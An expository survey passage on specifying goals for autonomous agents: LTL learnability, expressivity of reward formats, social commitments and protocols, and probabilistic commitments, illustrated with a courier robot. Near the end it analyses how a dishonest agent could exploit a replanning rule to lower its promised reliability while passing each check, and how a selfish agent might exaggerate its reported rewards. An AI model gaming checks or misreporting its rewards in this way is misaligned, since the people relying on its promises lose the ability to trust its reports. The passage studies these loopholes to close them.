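Even with a suitable reward, a robot may be unable to tell when it has learned enough. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses an example that amounts to a gate with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the other jams it forever with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot can practise as often as it likes, starting again after a jam, but must then choose one button.

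Until a press has some effect, the robot can only guess which button is which. If each press has an effect with probability p, the robot needs at least log(0.1) / log(1 − p) practice presses to keep its chance of choosing the wrong button to 5%. That is about 230 presses if p is 1%, but 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so it can't know how many presses are enough.

With a discounted reward, a mistake matters less as p gets smaller. If opening the gate earns 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and p is one in a million, the right button is worth about 0.0001, and the wrong one is almost as good. Under the formula "eventually open", the right button still succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0 for the wrong one.

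Yang and colleagues study when a learner can be guaranteed to probably find a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. They prove that this guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "Loaded within ten steps" meets this condition, but "◇ loaded" and "□ charged" don't. The deadline formula "¬five U delivered" doesn't either, because it doesn't imply that five o'clock will ever come. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

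Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee exists for "always" goals. Suppose the courier has to stay out of the river and parks on a slope above it. It will stay dry forever if its brakes never slip, but it is certain to end up in the river if they slip once in a million steps. No fixed number of tests can rule out a risk that small.

These results are for the worst case, so knowing more about the environment helps. If the robot knows that p is at least 1%, 230 presses are enough. A designer can also set a deadline, or accept an algorithm that eventually finds the best policy, with no limit on how long that takes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that such an algorithm exists for every LTL formula.

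In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers the earlier methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to set their key parameters. Shao's algorithm is also provably optimal and needs fewer samples. It uses the automaton's known structure to generate imagined experience, much as an agent with a reward machine can.

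### Comparing 17 formats

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani and colleagues, compares 17 formats for specifying an objective. One format can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues determined whether the first format can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs. The table lists five of the formats, with examples for the courier.

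| Format | What determines a policy's value | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted reward | use the same depot for both trips |
| Reward machine | expected discounted reward, with memory | never enter the park, where any chance of entering at each step is equally bad |
| LTL | probability that the formula is true | rank a punctual delivery above a late one, and a late one above none |
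| Average reward | average reward per step in the long run | save an hour on the first day |
| Any function of the run | expected value of a number given to each run | deliver with a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for more |

Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. They can't express the park goal because a discounted return changes only gradually as the robot's fixed chance of entering the park at each step rises from zero. The probability of satisfying the LTL formula "□¬park" (never enter the park) drops from 1 to 0 as soon as that chance is above zero, because the robot is then certain to enter eventually. Reward machines, LTL and average reward can each express something that the other two can't. The last format in the table includes the other four as special cases.

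Other formats are more expressive still. The most expressive lists the desired ordering of policies, which can represent any goal but requires the designer to work out the whole ordering. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no format is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They didn't analyse how hard each format is to optimise, so that part of the conclusion is their judgement.

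The restriction to policies without memory matters for intentions. Suppose one courier tosses a coin each morning to choose a depot for the whole day, while another tosses a coin before each trip. Both load at North on half of all mornings and half of all afternoons, so any format based only on how often a policy takes each action in each state must value them equally. The reward machine for the same-depot goal gives the first courier 10 and the second 5 on average. In the main comparison, formats based on such frequencies can express everything that reward machines can, but Subramani and colleagues point out that this stops being true when policies can depend on history.

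### Goals written as programs

A reward machine has finite memory, and an LTL formula is either true or false. A program that reads the record of a run and returns a score has neither limit. For example, it could give the courier robot 10 points for each parcel delivered after its first visit to base, and double the total if the robot never entered the park.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) use this format in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* to model goals that people invent for fun. They collected single-player games that people had made up and represented each as a program that scores a player's sequence of states and actions. The programs combine simpler conditions and can restrict when those conditions must hold. They also built a system that writes new programs for goals that resemble human ones. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

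In their 2026 overview of goal formats, Abel and Ho list reward programs as more expressive than Markov rewards and able to represent time and combine goals. They describe the programs' computational advantages only as "diverse". A program with an unlimited counter, for instance, may have no finite product with an MDP, so standard algorithms for finite MDPs can't be applied directly.

These programs fit the reward hypothesis in the sense that they output a single number. But the score alone doesn't show which rule the player was following. A courier that scores 40 may have delivered four parcels and driven through the park, or delivered two and stayed out of it.

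## Commitments between agents and the protocols built on them

A player's score doesn't show which rule the player was following, and it doesn't show whether anyone had a claim on the result. When the courier promises a parcel by five o'clock, the customer gains such a claim. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, describe a social commitment by four items:

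C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition becomes true. If the customer has to pay first, the courier's promise is

C(courier, customer, paid, delivered by five)

The deadline is part of the promised result. At four o'clock, before any delivery, "delivered by five" is false but can still become true. If five o'clock passes without a delivery, it stays false forever, so a checker can tell a broken promise from one that is still open.

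### The life cycle of a commitment

A commitment is conditional until its condition holds and detached afterwards. People would ordinarily call a detached commitment a debt. The table gives the main ways a commitment can change.

| What happens | Who can cause it | New status |
|---|---|---|
| The debtor creates the commitment | debtor | conditional, or detached if the condition already holds |
| The condition becomes true | anyone | detached |
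| The condition becomes impossible before it has held | anyone | expired |
| The result comes about | anyone | satisfied, or "discharged" |
| The result becomes impossible after the condition has held | anyone | violated |
| The debtor cancels | debtor | terminated if conditional, violated if detached |
| The creditor releases the debtor | creditor | terminated |

The debtor can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. Once the customer has paid, the courier can still cancel, but this counts as breaking the commitment, and only the customer can release the courier from it.

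A commitment binds only the agent that makes it. In an example from Telang and colleagues, a merchant commits to providing a coffee for $9, but the customer isn't committed to buying one. A commitment can also depend on a condition that nobody wants to happen. An insurer may commit to paying a driver's medical bills after an accident, but the driver has no goal of being injured.

*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) also defines two ways to transfer a commitment. A debtor can delegate it to a new debtor, and a creditor can assign it to a new creditor. Both operations end the old commitment and create a new one. If the courier delegates its delivery to a van, the van must deliver the parcel and the courier no longer has to.

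As written, the rule for delegation doesn't require the van or the customer to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that no agent can commit another, which Telang and colleagues adopt. They leave delegation to future work. A designer would probably want the van to agree first, and might want the courier to remain responsible if the van fails.

### Public and private meanings of messages

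Early languages for communication between agents defined messages by what the participants believe and intend, which researchers call a mentalist semantics. Under this semantics, a courier may inform the customer that the parcel is on board only if the courier believes it is and intends the customer to believe it.

Singh's main objection was that outsiders can't check whether an agent complies with such a definition. He also pointed out that these definitions can forbid useful messages. For example, if an agent may inform others only of what they don't already believe, it can't close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price.

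The alternative is to define a message by its effect on commitments. An offer then commits the sender regardless of intent, just as the winning bidder at an auction owes the price even if they never meant to buy.

In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers gave their differing positions on communication between agents. They agreed that in open systems, where different people build the agents, the meaning of communication must rest on social concepts, and that commitment is an important one. They also agreed that the mentalist language of FIPA, a standards body, is unsuitable for protocols in these systems. But Jones and Artikis argued that commitment alone isn't enough, and Dignum warned that flexible protocols need more computation.

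Costantini (2014), in *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems*, gives several reasons to take the agents' private reasoning into account. One is that a proposal to define FIPA's messages through commitments still relied on beliefs and intentions, since it required the sender of an "inform" message to believe its content. Another is that when a university receives an application, the outcome depends on the university's own criteria and on outside sources such as school rankings, and looking up a ranking has little to do with commitments.

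Costantini also describes a system in which an "institutional" agent observes every message and records commitments. If every message had to be based on commitments, messages to this agent would need a second institutional agent to record them, and so on without end.

These points show that commitments can't explain everything an agent does with a message. Beliefs and intentions help explain why an agent sent a message and how the receiver will react, while commitments specify what the message changed between the two agents. These points don't answer the objection that outsiders can't check an agent's beliefs and intentions, but that objection is weaker if everyone can inspect the programs. In AgentSpeak, for instance, a belief is an entry in a list. An agent built on a language model may have no such list, so the case for public meanings is stronger for such agents.

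### A purchase as a commitment machine

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Designers often write it as a fixed sequence. In NetBill, a protocol for selling electronic goods, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key.

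A fixed sequence of messages rules out some harmless variations. A merchant may want to advertise by sending a quote that nobody requested, or to send a trial copy of some software. A customer in a hurry may want to accept without asking the price. Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines*, allow for these cases by specifying what each message means and leaving the order open.

| Message | What it makes true |
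|---|---|
| Request | the customer has asked for a quote |
| Quote | C(merchant, customer, accepted, goods) and C(merchant, customer, paid, receipt) |
| Acceptance | "accepted", which stands for C(customer, merchant, goods, paid) |
| Goods | the customer has the goods, and C(merchant, customer, paid, receipt) |
| Payment | the customer has paid |
| Receipt | the customer has the receipt |

The quote commits the merchant to sending the goods if the customer accepts. The customer accepts by committing to pay if the goods arrive. So neither side has to make an unconditional promise before the other has promised anything.

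In the usual order, the messages after the request have the following effects.

| After this message | The customer owes | The merchant owes |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | nothing | the goods if the customer accepts, a receipt if the customer pays |
| Acceptance | payment if the goods arrive | the goods, and a receipt if the customer pays |
| Goods | payment | a receipt if the customer pays |
| Payment | nothing | a receipt |
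| Receipt | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the merchant starts by sending the goods. The customer owes nothing, and the merchant owes a receipt if the customer pays. If the customer pays, the merchant owes the receipt and sends it. If the customer instead starts by accepting, the customer owes payment if the goods arrive, and the rest follows as before. All three orders end with the customer having paid and having both the goods and the receipt. The protocol allows all three because it specifies which final states are acceptable, not how the agents must reach them.

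The order of messages still affects who is at fault if the exchange stops early. Yolum and Singh call a run complete if no unconditional commitment is open. A run that stops after the goods arrive is incomplete if the customer had accepted the offer, but complete if the merchant sent the goods unasked. The last message is the same in both cases, so a checker needs a record of the earlier ones.

An agent that can reason with logical formulas can run a commitment machine directly. For simpler agents, Yolum and Singh convert it into an ordinary finite state machine, which has numbered states and a list of permitted moves. They prove that the converted machine never allows a run that the commitment machine forbids. But it can leave out some runs that the commitment machine allows, unless the designer has listed enough states. For example, their basic list for NetBill has no state in which the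 goods have arrived but the customer has neither paid nor promised to pay. The converted machine therefore can't handle unsolicited goods until someone adds that state.

Like a reward machine, the converted machine uses a finite memory to keep track of an exchange, but it has no rewards. It also no longer represents commitments. An agent that follows it will send the right messages, but nobody can tell from state 5 alone that the customer owes a payment.

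### Monitoring commitments with the event calculus

Yolum and Singh use the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects, to work out who is committed to what at a given time. Happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at time t, and HoldsAt(f, t) means that fact f is true at time t. Initiates(e, f, t) means that e occurring at t makes f start being true, and Terminates(e, f, t) means that it makes f stop being true. Once initiated, a fact holds until an event terminates it.

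Commitments are facts too, so a few rules are enough to update them. Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism for Discovering Semantic Relationships among Agent Communication Protocols*, give a compact version. They write C(x, y, p) for an unconditional commitment by x to y, and CC(x, y, c, p) for one with the condition c. The first rule ends a commitment when the debtor keeps it:

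HoldsAt(C(x, y, p), t) ∧ Happens(e(x), t) ∧ Initiates(e(x), p, t) → Terminates(e(x), C(x, y, p), t)

Here e(x) is an event that x causes. The other rule turns a conditional commitment into an unconditional one when the creditor meets the condition:

HoldsAt(CC(x, y, c, p), t) ∧ Happens(e(y), t) ∧ Initiates(e(y), c, t) → Initiates(e(y), C(x, y, p), t) ∧ Terminates(e(y), CC(x, y, c, p), t)

Suppose the log of a sale records unsolicited goods at time 1, payment at time 2 and a receipt at time 3. Delivering the goods creates the conditional commitment CC(merchant, customer, paid, receipt). Payment replaces this with the unconditional commitment C(merchant, customer, receipt), and sending the receipt discharges that commitment. If the log stops at time 2, a checker with only the log and the rules can detect that the commitment is still open, which is evidence that the merchant has failed to comply.

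Small differences in the rules can change whether a commitment counts as satisfied. Suppose a neighbour picks up the courier's parcel and delivers it to the customer. Under Telang and colleagues' life cycle, the courier's commitment is satisfied, because it doesn't matter who brings about the result. Under Berges and colleagues' rule, it stays open, because the courier didn't cause the delivery. The agents therefore have to agree on the rules as well as the messages.

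Agents can also use the same rules for planning. Yolum and Singh used a planner to find ways to reach a state in which the merchant had sent some software and the customer owed payment. It found two runs, one consisting of a quote, an acceptance and the goods, and the other leaving out the quote. An agent can replan this way when the other side does something unexpected.

### Many orders at once

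A merchant with many orders has to match each payment to the right one. Unless the protocol sets a deadline, a commitment that is still open may be late rather than violated. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) combines two languages that address these problems.

BSPL is a language for specifying information protocols. A protocol states what information each message contains and what its sender must already know, and these requirements determine the sequence of messages. In a purchase, for example, a quote introduces an order number, an item and a price. A payment must include an existing order number, so a customer can't pay before receiving a quote. The order number also distinguishes one purchase from another.

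Cupid defines commitments as queries over a database of such messages. This is King and colleagues' example, in which the merchant is the debtor and the customer the creditor:

```
commitment Purchase M to C
  create quote
  detach pay [, quote + 10]
  discharge ship [, pay + 5]
```

The customer must pay within ten time units of the quote, and the shipment must follow within five units of the payment. Applied to three orders, the query might give these results:

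| Order | Quote | Payment | Shipment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 | discharged |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | none | expired, because the payment was late |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | violated, because the shipment was late |

### Agents that have seen different messages

The event-calculus checker had a complete log, but in a decentralised system each agent knows only the messages it has sent or received. Suppose the customer pays through an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer knows that the payment has detached the merchant's commitment and expects a shipment, but the merchant has seen no payment and doesn't know that it now has to ship the goods.

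King and colleagues want the agents' commitments to be aligned, which means that whenever the creditor infers that a commitment is in force, the debtor does too. The reverse isn't necessary. A merchant that has sent a quote knows it is committed, and no harm results if the customer hasn't read the quote yet.

The Tosca method takes a protocol and its commitments and generates the extra messages needed for alignment. In the escrow case, it adds a message in which the customer forwards the payment details to the merchant. Late deliveries can require forwarding too. If a separate shipping firm delivers the goods after the deadline, the customer knows that the merchant has broken its commitment, but the merchant doesn't know until someone tells it about the delivery.

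If a protocol could run to completion without contradictory messages, Tosca guarantees that it still can after the additions. For alignment, Tosca guarantees only progress, so the agents may still disagree while a message is on its way.

### How goals lead to commitments

Commitments are public, but agents usually make them for private reasons. Telang and colleagues connect an agent's commitments to its goals with a set of rules that the agent may follow. They write a goal as G(agent, success condition, failure condition), and no agent can inspect another's goals.

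Suppose the courier robot needs to recharge at North but can't plug itself in. Under the rule called "entice", it can offer the depot something in return:

C(courier, depot, charged, crates moved)

The condition of this commitment is the same as the success condition of the courier's goal. If the depot accepts the bargain, it adopts the goal of charging the robot. Charging the robot both satisfies the courier's goal and detaches its commitment. The courier now owes the depot some work, but the goal that led it to make the offer gives it no further reason to do that work. It is in a similar position to Kavka's toxin drinker, who already has the money when it is time to drink.

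When a courier has committed to moving crates but does not have the goal of moving them, the rule called "deliver" has it adopt that goal, while the rule called "give up" lets it cancel the commitment. Telang and colleagues note that an agent may be better off breaking a commitment and accepting the sanctions. So an agent can lack the matching goal and still owe the result it committed to.

Whenever an agent's goals and commitments don't fit together, they will provably fit together at some later point. The proof assumes that agents follow the rules and eventually act on every goal and commitment, and that no agent keeps suspending and resuming a top-level goal forever.

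This guarantee is limited because an agent can remove a mismatch by breaking a promise. If the courier has committed to moving the crates but has no goal to do so, cancelling the commitment removes the mismatch. Proving that the agents achieve their goals would require further assumptions about what they can do, how persistent they are and whether all their goals can be achieved together. Telang and colleagues leave that proof to later work. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) extends the theory to commitments to keep something true, such as keeping a parcel cold.

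### What a private reward leaves out

Telang and colleagues keep penalties separate from the commitment itself. An organisation usually sets the penalties, as when an online marketplace closes the account of a buyer who wins an auction and doesn't pay. A designer could try to translate a commitment into a reward by using only the penalty and recording open commitments in the state, since a large enough fine will usually make a courier deliver on time.

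The other parts of the life cycle are harder to reproduce. Suppose the customer no longer needs the parcel and releases the robot at three o'clock. The fine has to disappear, or the robot will make a pointless trip. But it must disappear only when the customer releases the robot, not when a shopkeeper tells it not to bother. If the customer assigns the claim to a neighbour, the power to release the robot passes to the neighbour.

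Delegation can create a loophole. If the courier escapes the fine as soon as it names another debtor, its best policy may be to name a van that never agreed to make the delivery.

The designer can deal with each case by adding to the state. Once every case is covered, the state records the debtor, the creditor, the condition, the result and the current status, which together make up the whole commitment. The reward adds only how much the robot loses by breaking it.

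The amount of the fine also doesn't show what counts as a breach. Compare two promises the courier might make to a customer who has paid:

C(courier, customer, paid, delivered by five)

C(courier, customer, paid, delivered by five or 20 refunded)

Suppose one courier promises to deliver on time, and the marketplace fines it 20 if it is late. Another promises either to deliver on time or to refund 20. If each courier's reward includes only the loss of 20, both have the same reason to be punctual. But if both are late, the first has broken its promise, while the second can keep its promise by paying the refund. The customer may reasonably trust them differently next time.

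A system can use both commitments and scalar reward if it handles them in separate components. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) divides each agent into three components. A private reasoner makes the decisions, a filter checks outgoing messages against the protocol, and a third component works out commitments and other social facts from the messages the agent has sent and received. The reasoner could be a reward maximiser, and other agents wouldn't need to know its reward to work out what it owes them. Because the filter checks only messages, it can't make a buyer pay, though it can block a payment message that doesn't fit the protocol.

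## Keeping a promise under uncertainty: penalties and constraints

An agent's own decisions have to ensure that it keeps its promises, because a filter on messages can't. But when success is uncertain, it isn't obvious which decisions keep a promise. Under the life cycle of a commitment, a courier that promised to arrive by five o'clock violates its commitment if it arrives later, even if it took the most reliable route and a bridge failed. The same courier keeps its commitment if it takes a reckless short cut and arrives on time by luck.

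After promising, the courier may also learn that it would rather do something else, perhaps because a better-paid job has turned up. If it is free to drop the delivery whenever that happens, the customer can't rely on the promise. Attaching conditions to the promise doesn't necessarily help. *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) points out that one such condition could be that no better option comes along.

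### Promising a policy instead of an outcome

One answer is that the debtor should commit only to its policy, because that is what it controls. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*. In an earlier paper with the same title, Durfee and Singh argued that when actions have uncertain outcomes, commitments can only be probabilistic.

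A promise of this kind specifies a set of states Φ, a time T and a probability ρ. The debtor may follow any policy π that satisfies

Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π) ≥ ρ

where S_T is the state at time T and s₀ is the state in which the debtor made the promise. Among these policies, it may choose whichever earns it the most reward.

In this commitment, the probability is set first and limits what the courier may decide. A forecast could use the same formula, but it would change when the courier changed its mind. Zhang and colleagues compare the commitment to a surgeon's commitment to a patient. The surgeon can still deserve the patient's trust if the operation fails, or if the surgeon discovers a more urgent problem and treats that instead.

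### A penalty and a constraint compared

Suppose the courier can take a safe route, which gets the parcel there by five with probability 0.95 and earns 5. A fast route succeeds with probability 0.6 but earns 10, because it leaves time for another job. The designer could subtract a penalty K from the reward if the parcel is late. The safe route is then worth 5 − 0.05K and the fast one 10 − 0.4K, so the courier takes the safe route only if K is above 5/0.35, or about 14.3. If the fast route earns 20 instead, K has to be above 15/0.35, or about 42.9.

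| Penalty | Safe route | Fast route, earning 10 | Fast route, earning 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.5 | −10 | 0 |

With a penalty of 20, the courier is reliable until the better job appears. A constraint of 0.9 doesn't need retuning, because always taking the fast route violates it no matter how much that route earns. The customer can also plan around the 0.9 without knowing anything about the courier's other jobs. With a penalty, as Zhang and colleagues note, the creditor knows it will be compensated if the debtor backs out, but not how likely the debtor is to back out.

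There is still a good argument for penalties. Suppose a late parcel costs the customer 30 and the courier must pay that amount. When the fast route earns 20, switching to it gains the courier 15 and adds 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 to the expected compensation. The courier gains overall and the payment covers the customer's loss, so a constraint would forbid a change that harms nobody. This argument works only if someone can put a price on lateness and money makes up for it. A constraint makes more sense when the customer needs the parcel itself.

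### Why the best policy tosses a coin

The safe route is slightly more reliable than a promise of 0.9 requires. The courier can use this slack by taking the safe route with probability x and the fast one otherwise, as long as

0.95x + 0.6(1 − x) ≥ 0.9

The smallest x that satisfies this is 6/7, or about 86%. The courier then earns 5 × 6/7 + 10 × 1/7, or about 5.71, compared with 5 if it always takes the safe route. Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent with such a promise can sometimes earn strictly more by randomising, whereas an ordinary MDP with a known state always has an optimal deterministic policy.

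A penalty therefore can't make this mixture the only best choice. At a penalty of exactly 100/7, about 14.3, both routes are worth about 4.29, and so is the mixture. The courier could then do equally well by taking the fast route every time, which breaks the promise. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the constraint is about how often the courier would succeed across all possible runs, not about what happened earlier in this one.

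The customer may object that on one trip in seven its parcel has only a 60% chance. If it wants a chance of at least 90% even after the coin has landed, it needs a stronger promise, which can be kept only by always taking the safe route.

An MDP with added limits of this kind is a constrained MDP, and linear programming can solve it. The unknowns x(s, a) are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises

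Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

while requiring that the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the first and last states, and that the total for the promised states at time T be at least ρ. The policy then takes each action in proportion to its x(s, a).

Solving such a program also gives the penalty that corresponds to the constraint. Between 60% and 95%, each extra percentage point of reliability lowers the courier's expected reward by about 0.143, which corresponds to a penalty of 14.3. If the fast route's reward rises to 20, the penalty rises to 42.9, but the promise stays the same. The agent can therefore calculate the penalty from the promise and its current rewards.

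The drawback of promising a policy is that one late parcel doesn't show that the promise was broken. Suppose the courier makes ten separate deliveries. If each has a 90% chance of being on time, the probability that three or more are late is about 7%. If the courier always takes the fast route, that probability is about 83%. A customer can therefore detect a dishonest courier from a long record, but would have to inspect the policy to judge a single delivery. The original kind of promise, "delivered by five", is much easier to check.

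### When the agent learns about its rewards

Now suppose the fast route is equally likely to earn 10 or 20, and the courier finds out which just before choosing. It could ignore this information and plan for the average of 15, or decide in advance how to respond to each value.

| Plan | Chance of taking the fast route if it earns 10 | If it earns 20 | Overall reliability | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
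| Ignore the news | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.9 | 6.43 |
| Respond to the news | 0 | 2/7 | 0.9 | 7.14 |

The second plan uses the unreliable trips only on the days when they are most profitable. The parcel then has only an 85% chance of arriving on time, compared with 95% on other days. The 2016 definition allows this because it averages over what the debtor might learn as well as over luck.

Planning in advance for everything an agent might learn quickly becomes infeasible. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated rover that collects rock samples and promises to leave the area by a deadline. Even with a 3 × 3 grid, three rocks and six time steps, a complete plan would have to cover about 100 million combinations of position and belief. They therefore compared a rover that planned once for the average reward with one that replanned as it learned. On the largest problem, a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks and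 49 steps, replanning raised the total reward from 28.00 to 53.58 but increased computation time from 8 to 55 seconds.

But replanning makes it harder to say whether the agent is still keeping its promise. Suppose only the safe route is open, and there is a 10% chance of roadworks, which the courier would discover only on the way. It can be sure of arriving on time if the road is clear, but has only a 50% chance if it meets roadworks, so its overall chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Once it meets roadworks, no plan gives it a 90% chance, so it can't apply the original promise again from there.

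The 2016 method required instead that the steps already taken and the new plan together give 90%, as seen from the start. This rule has a loophole:

1. If the courier meets roadworks, it can give up. Delivering whenever the road is clear would be enough for 90%.
2. If the road is clear, it can give up with probability 1/18. Doing its best at the roadworks would make up the difference, since 0.9 × 17/18 + 0.05 = 0.9.
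3. Each new plan passes the test, but a courier that uses both excuses delivers on time with probability 0.9 × 17/18 = 0.85.

In their 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier rule generally worked correctly, but that a dishonest agent could exploit it in some cases. Their new rule requires each new plan to be at least as likely to succeed, from the agent's current situation, as the previous plan. The courier must therefore keep its 50% chance at the roadworks and its certainty on the clear road. It can still change how it delivers, but it can't justify a lower chance of success by pointing to what it would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

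### A promise that holds in every model

The customer might not accept 85% on the courier's most profitable days, and the courier might have no idea how likely those days are. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) address both problems in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*. Their agent has a list of MDPs it might be in, with no probabilities attached, and must reach the promised state with probability ρ in every one. Within that limit, it minimises its maximum regret, which is the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned, while keeping the same promise, if it had known the true MDP from the start.

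In one of their tests, an agent starts in state A and promises to be back there at the end. It can stay where it is for a known reward, 2 in A or 3 in B, or for an unknown one. The unknown reward is always the same within a state, and is 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. Moving between the states earns nothing. Over 13 steps, the methods had these results:

| Method | Greatest regret |
|---|---|
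| Use the best plan for one of the possible MDPs | 31 |
| Ignore what it learns | 22 |
| Limit the regret from each step separately | 21 |
| Plan for what it may learn | 5 |

The last method tries the unknown reward in A, moves to B and tries the other one, then does whatever gives the most reward until it has to return. In the worst case, both unknown rewards are the lowest possible. The agent then earns 28 in total, while one that knew this in advance could have gone straight to B and earned 33. The agent keeps its promise in either case, so the remaining regret comes only from exploring.

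### Choosing what to promise

In the examples so far, the promised probability is given. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, ask how two agents should choose that probability to maximise the sum of their rewards.

Suppose the customer can either rely on the courier, for a parcel worth 20 if it is on time and nothing if it is late, or buy a substitute worth 10. It picks whichever is better given the promise, so a promise of ρ is worth the larger of 10 and 20ρ to it. If the fast route earns 10, the rewards are:

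| Promised probability | Courier | Customer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 5.71 | 18 | 23.71 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 24 |

Plotted against the promised probability, the courier's reward is flat up to 0.6 and then falls in a straight line to 0.95, the highest probability the courier can promise. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed deadline, the debtor's graph consists of straight pieces that slope down more and more steeply, and under mild assumptions the creditor's graph bends upwards. The sum of the two rewards is therefore always highest at an end of one of the debtor's straight pieces. The agents need to check only those points, and here they would agree on 0.95.

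In practice, the debtor may not know what the creditor wants. In one method, the debtor sends the creditor a short list of possible promises, along with the reward the debtor would get under each. The creditor adds its own reward to the debtor's and picks the promise with the highest sum. To build the list, the debtor repeatedly adds the promise that most improves the expected result. A list of two built this way is guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of what the best possible list of two would.

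The tests used 50 versions of a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. A chef promises to have a chopped tomato ready for a waiter, while also watching a pot that may boil over. On a scale where 0 means no promise and 100 means that a central planner controls both agents and sees everything, lists of two and five promises scored 99.6 and 99.8. A random promise scored 14.5, so most of the benefit came from choosing the promise well. The method relies on both agents reporting their rewards honestly, which is reasonable when they share an aim. A selfish courier would have a reason to exaggerate how much reward it loses by being reliable.

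### Keeping something true

A depot might promise that its gate will be open by three o'clock, or that a gate already open will stay open until three. Both promises restrict the depot's policy in the same way, by specifying a state, a time and a probability. But researchers had found it much harder to coordinate agents with the second kind of promise, and had assumed that the difficulty lay with the promiser. In *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) trace the difficulty to the agent that relies on the promise.

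This agent knows the probability for only one moment and has to guess what will happen before then. If it is waiting for a gate to open, it can safely assume that the gate will stay closed until the deadline, because an earlier opening would only help. It has no equally safe assumption to make about a gate that may close.

Their example is a corridor with positions 0 to 14 and a gate between 0 and 1. An agent starts at position 5 and has 15 steps. It earns 1 for each step it spends at either end, so it can earn 6 by going to the far end, or 10 by going to the near end if the gate is open.

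1. Suppose the gate is closed and the promise is that it will be open by step 9. The agent assumes it will open no earlier, so it heads for the far end. In fact the gate opens at step 4, when the agent has already reached position 9 and does better to continue. It earns 6 instead of 10.
2. Suppose instead that the gate is open, with no guarantee that it will stay open until step 7. Assuming that it will close at once, the agent sets off for the far end. After one step the gate is still open, so the agent now assumes that it will stay open until step 7 and turns back. The gate closes at step 6, just as the agent arrives. There is no time left to reach the far end, and it earns nothing.

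For promises to open the gate, they prove that the agent's loss can't exceed the difference between a gate that is always open and one that is always closed, which here is 4. The loss of 10 in the second case shows that this limit doesn't hold for promises to keep the gate open, because the agent loses most when the gate closes just before it is needed, rather than immediately.

They also tried more elaborate guesses about when the gate would close, but none worked reliably. Having the promiser give probabilities for several times instead of one helped much more, though it made little difference to promises to open the gate, which were already easy to use. A more detailed promise leaves the promiser less free to change its plans, so the best amount of detail depends on what the other agent has to do with the promise.

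### Promises that change what others do

In all these cases the promise burdens the debtor and benefits the creditor. A promise can also benefit the agent that makes it, by changing how others act. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* is the classic account of how people can gain in bargaining by visibly giving up some of their options.

Suppose the courier robot and a van approach a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 10 and the one that waits gets 6. If both wait, each gets 5, and if both go, they collide and each gets −20. If the courier is certain to go, the van does best by waiting. So if the courier locks its controls on "go" and the van sees this, the van waits and the courier gets 10. If the van doesn't see it and is equally likely to go or wait, the locked courier gets −5 on average, while waiting would have given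 it 5.5.

In an ordinary MDP, removing options can never raise the best return an agent can achieve, because the agent could have ignored those options. Removing them can help here because the van reacts to the courier's policy. A private penalty for waiting would make the courier go as reliably as the lock does, but it wouldn't make the van wait. Preserving a commitment's public meaning can therefore matter to the agent that makes it as well as to the creditor.

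A one-sided commitment isn't always enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent that binds itself to cooperate gives the other a chance to exploit it, so it has to commit on condition that the other does too.

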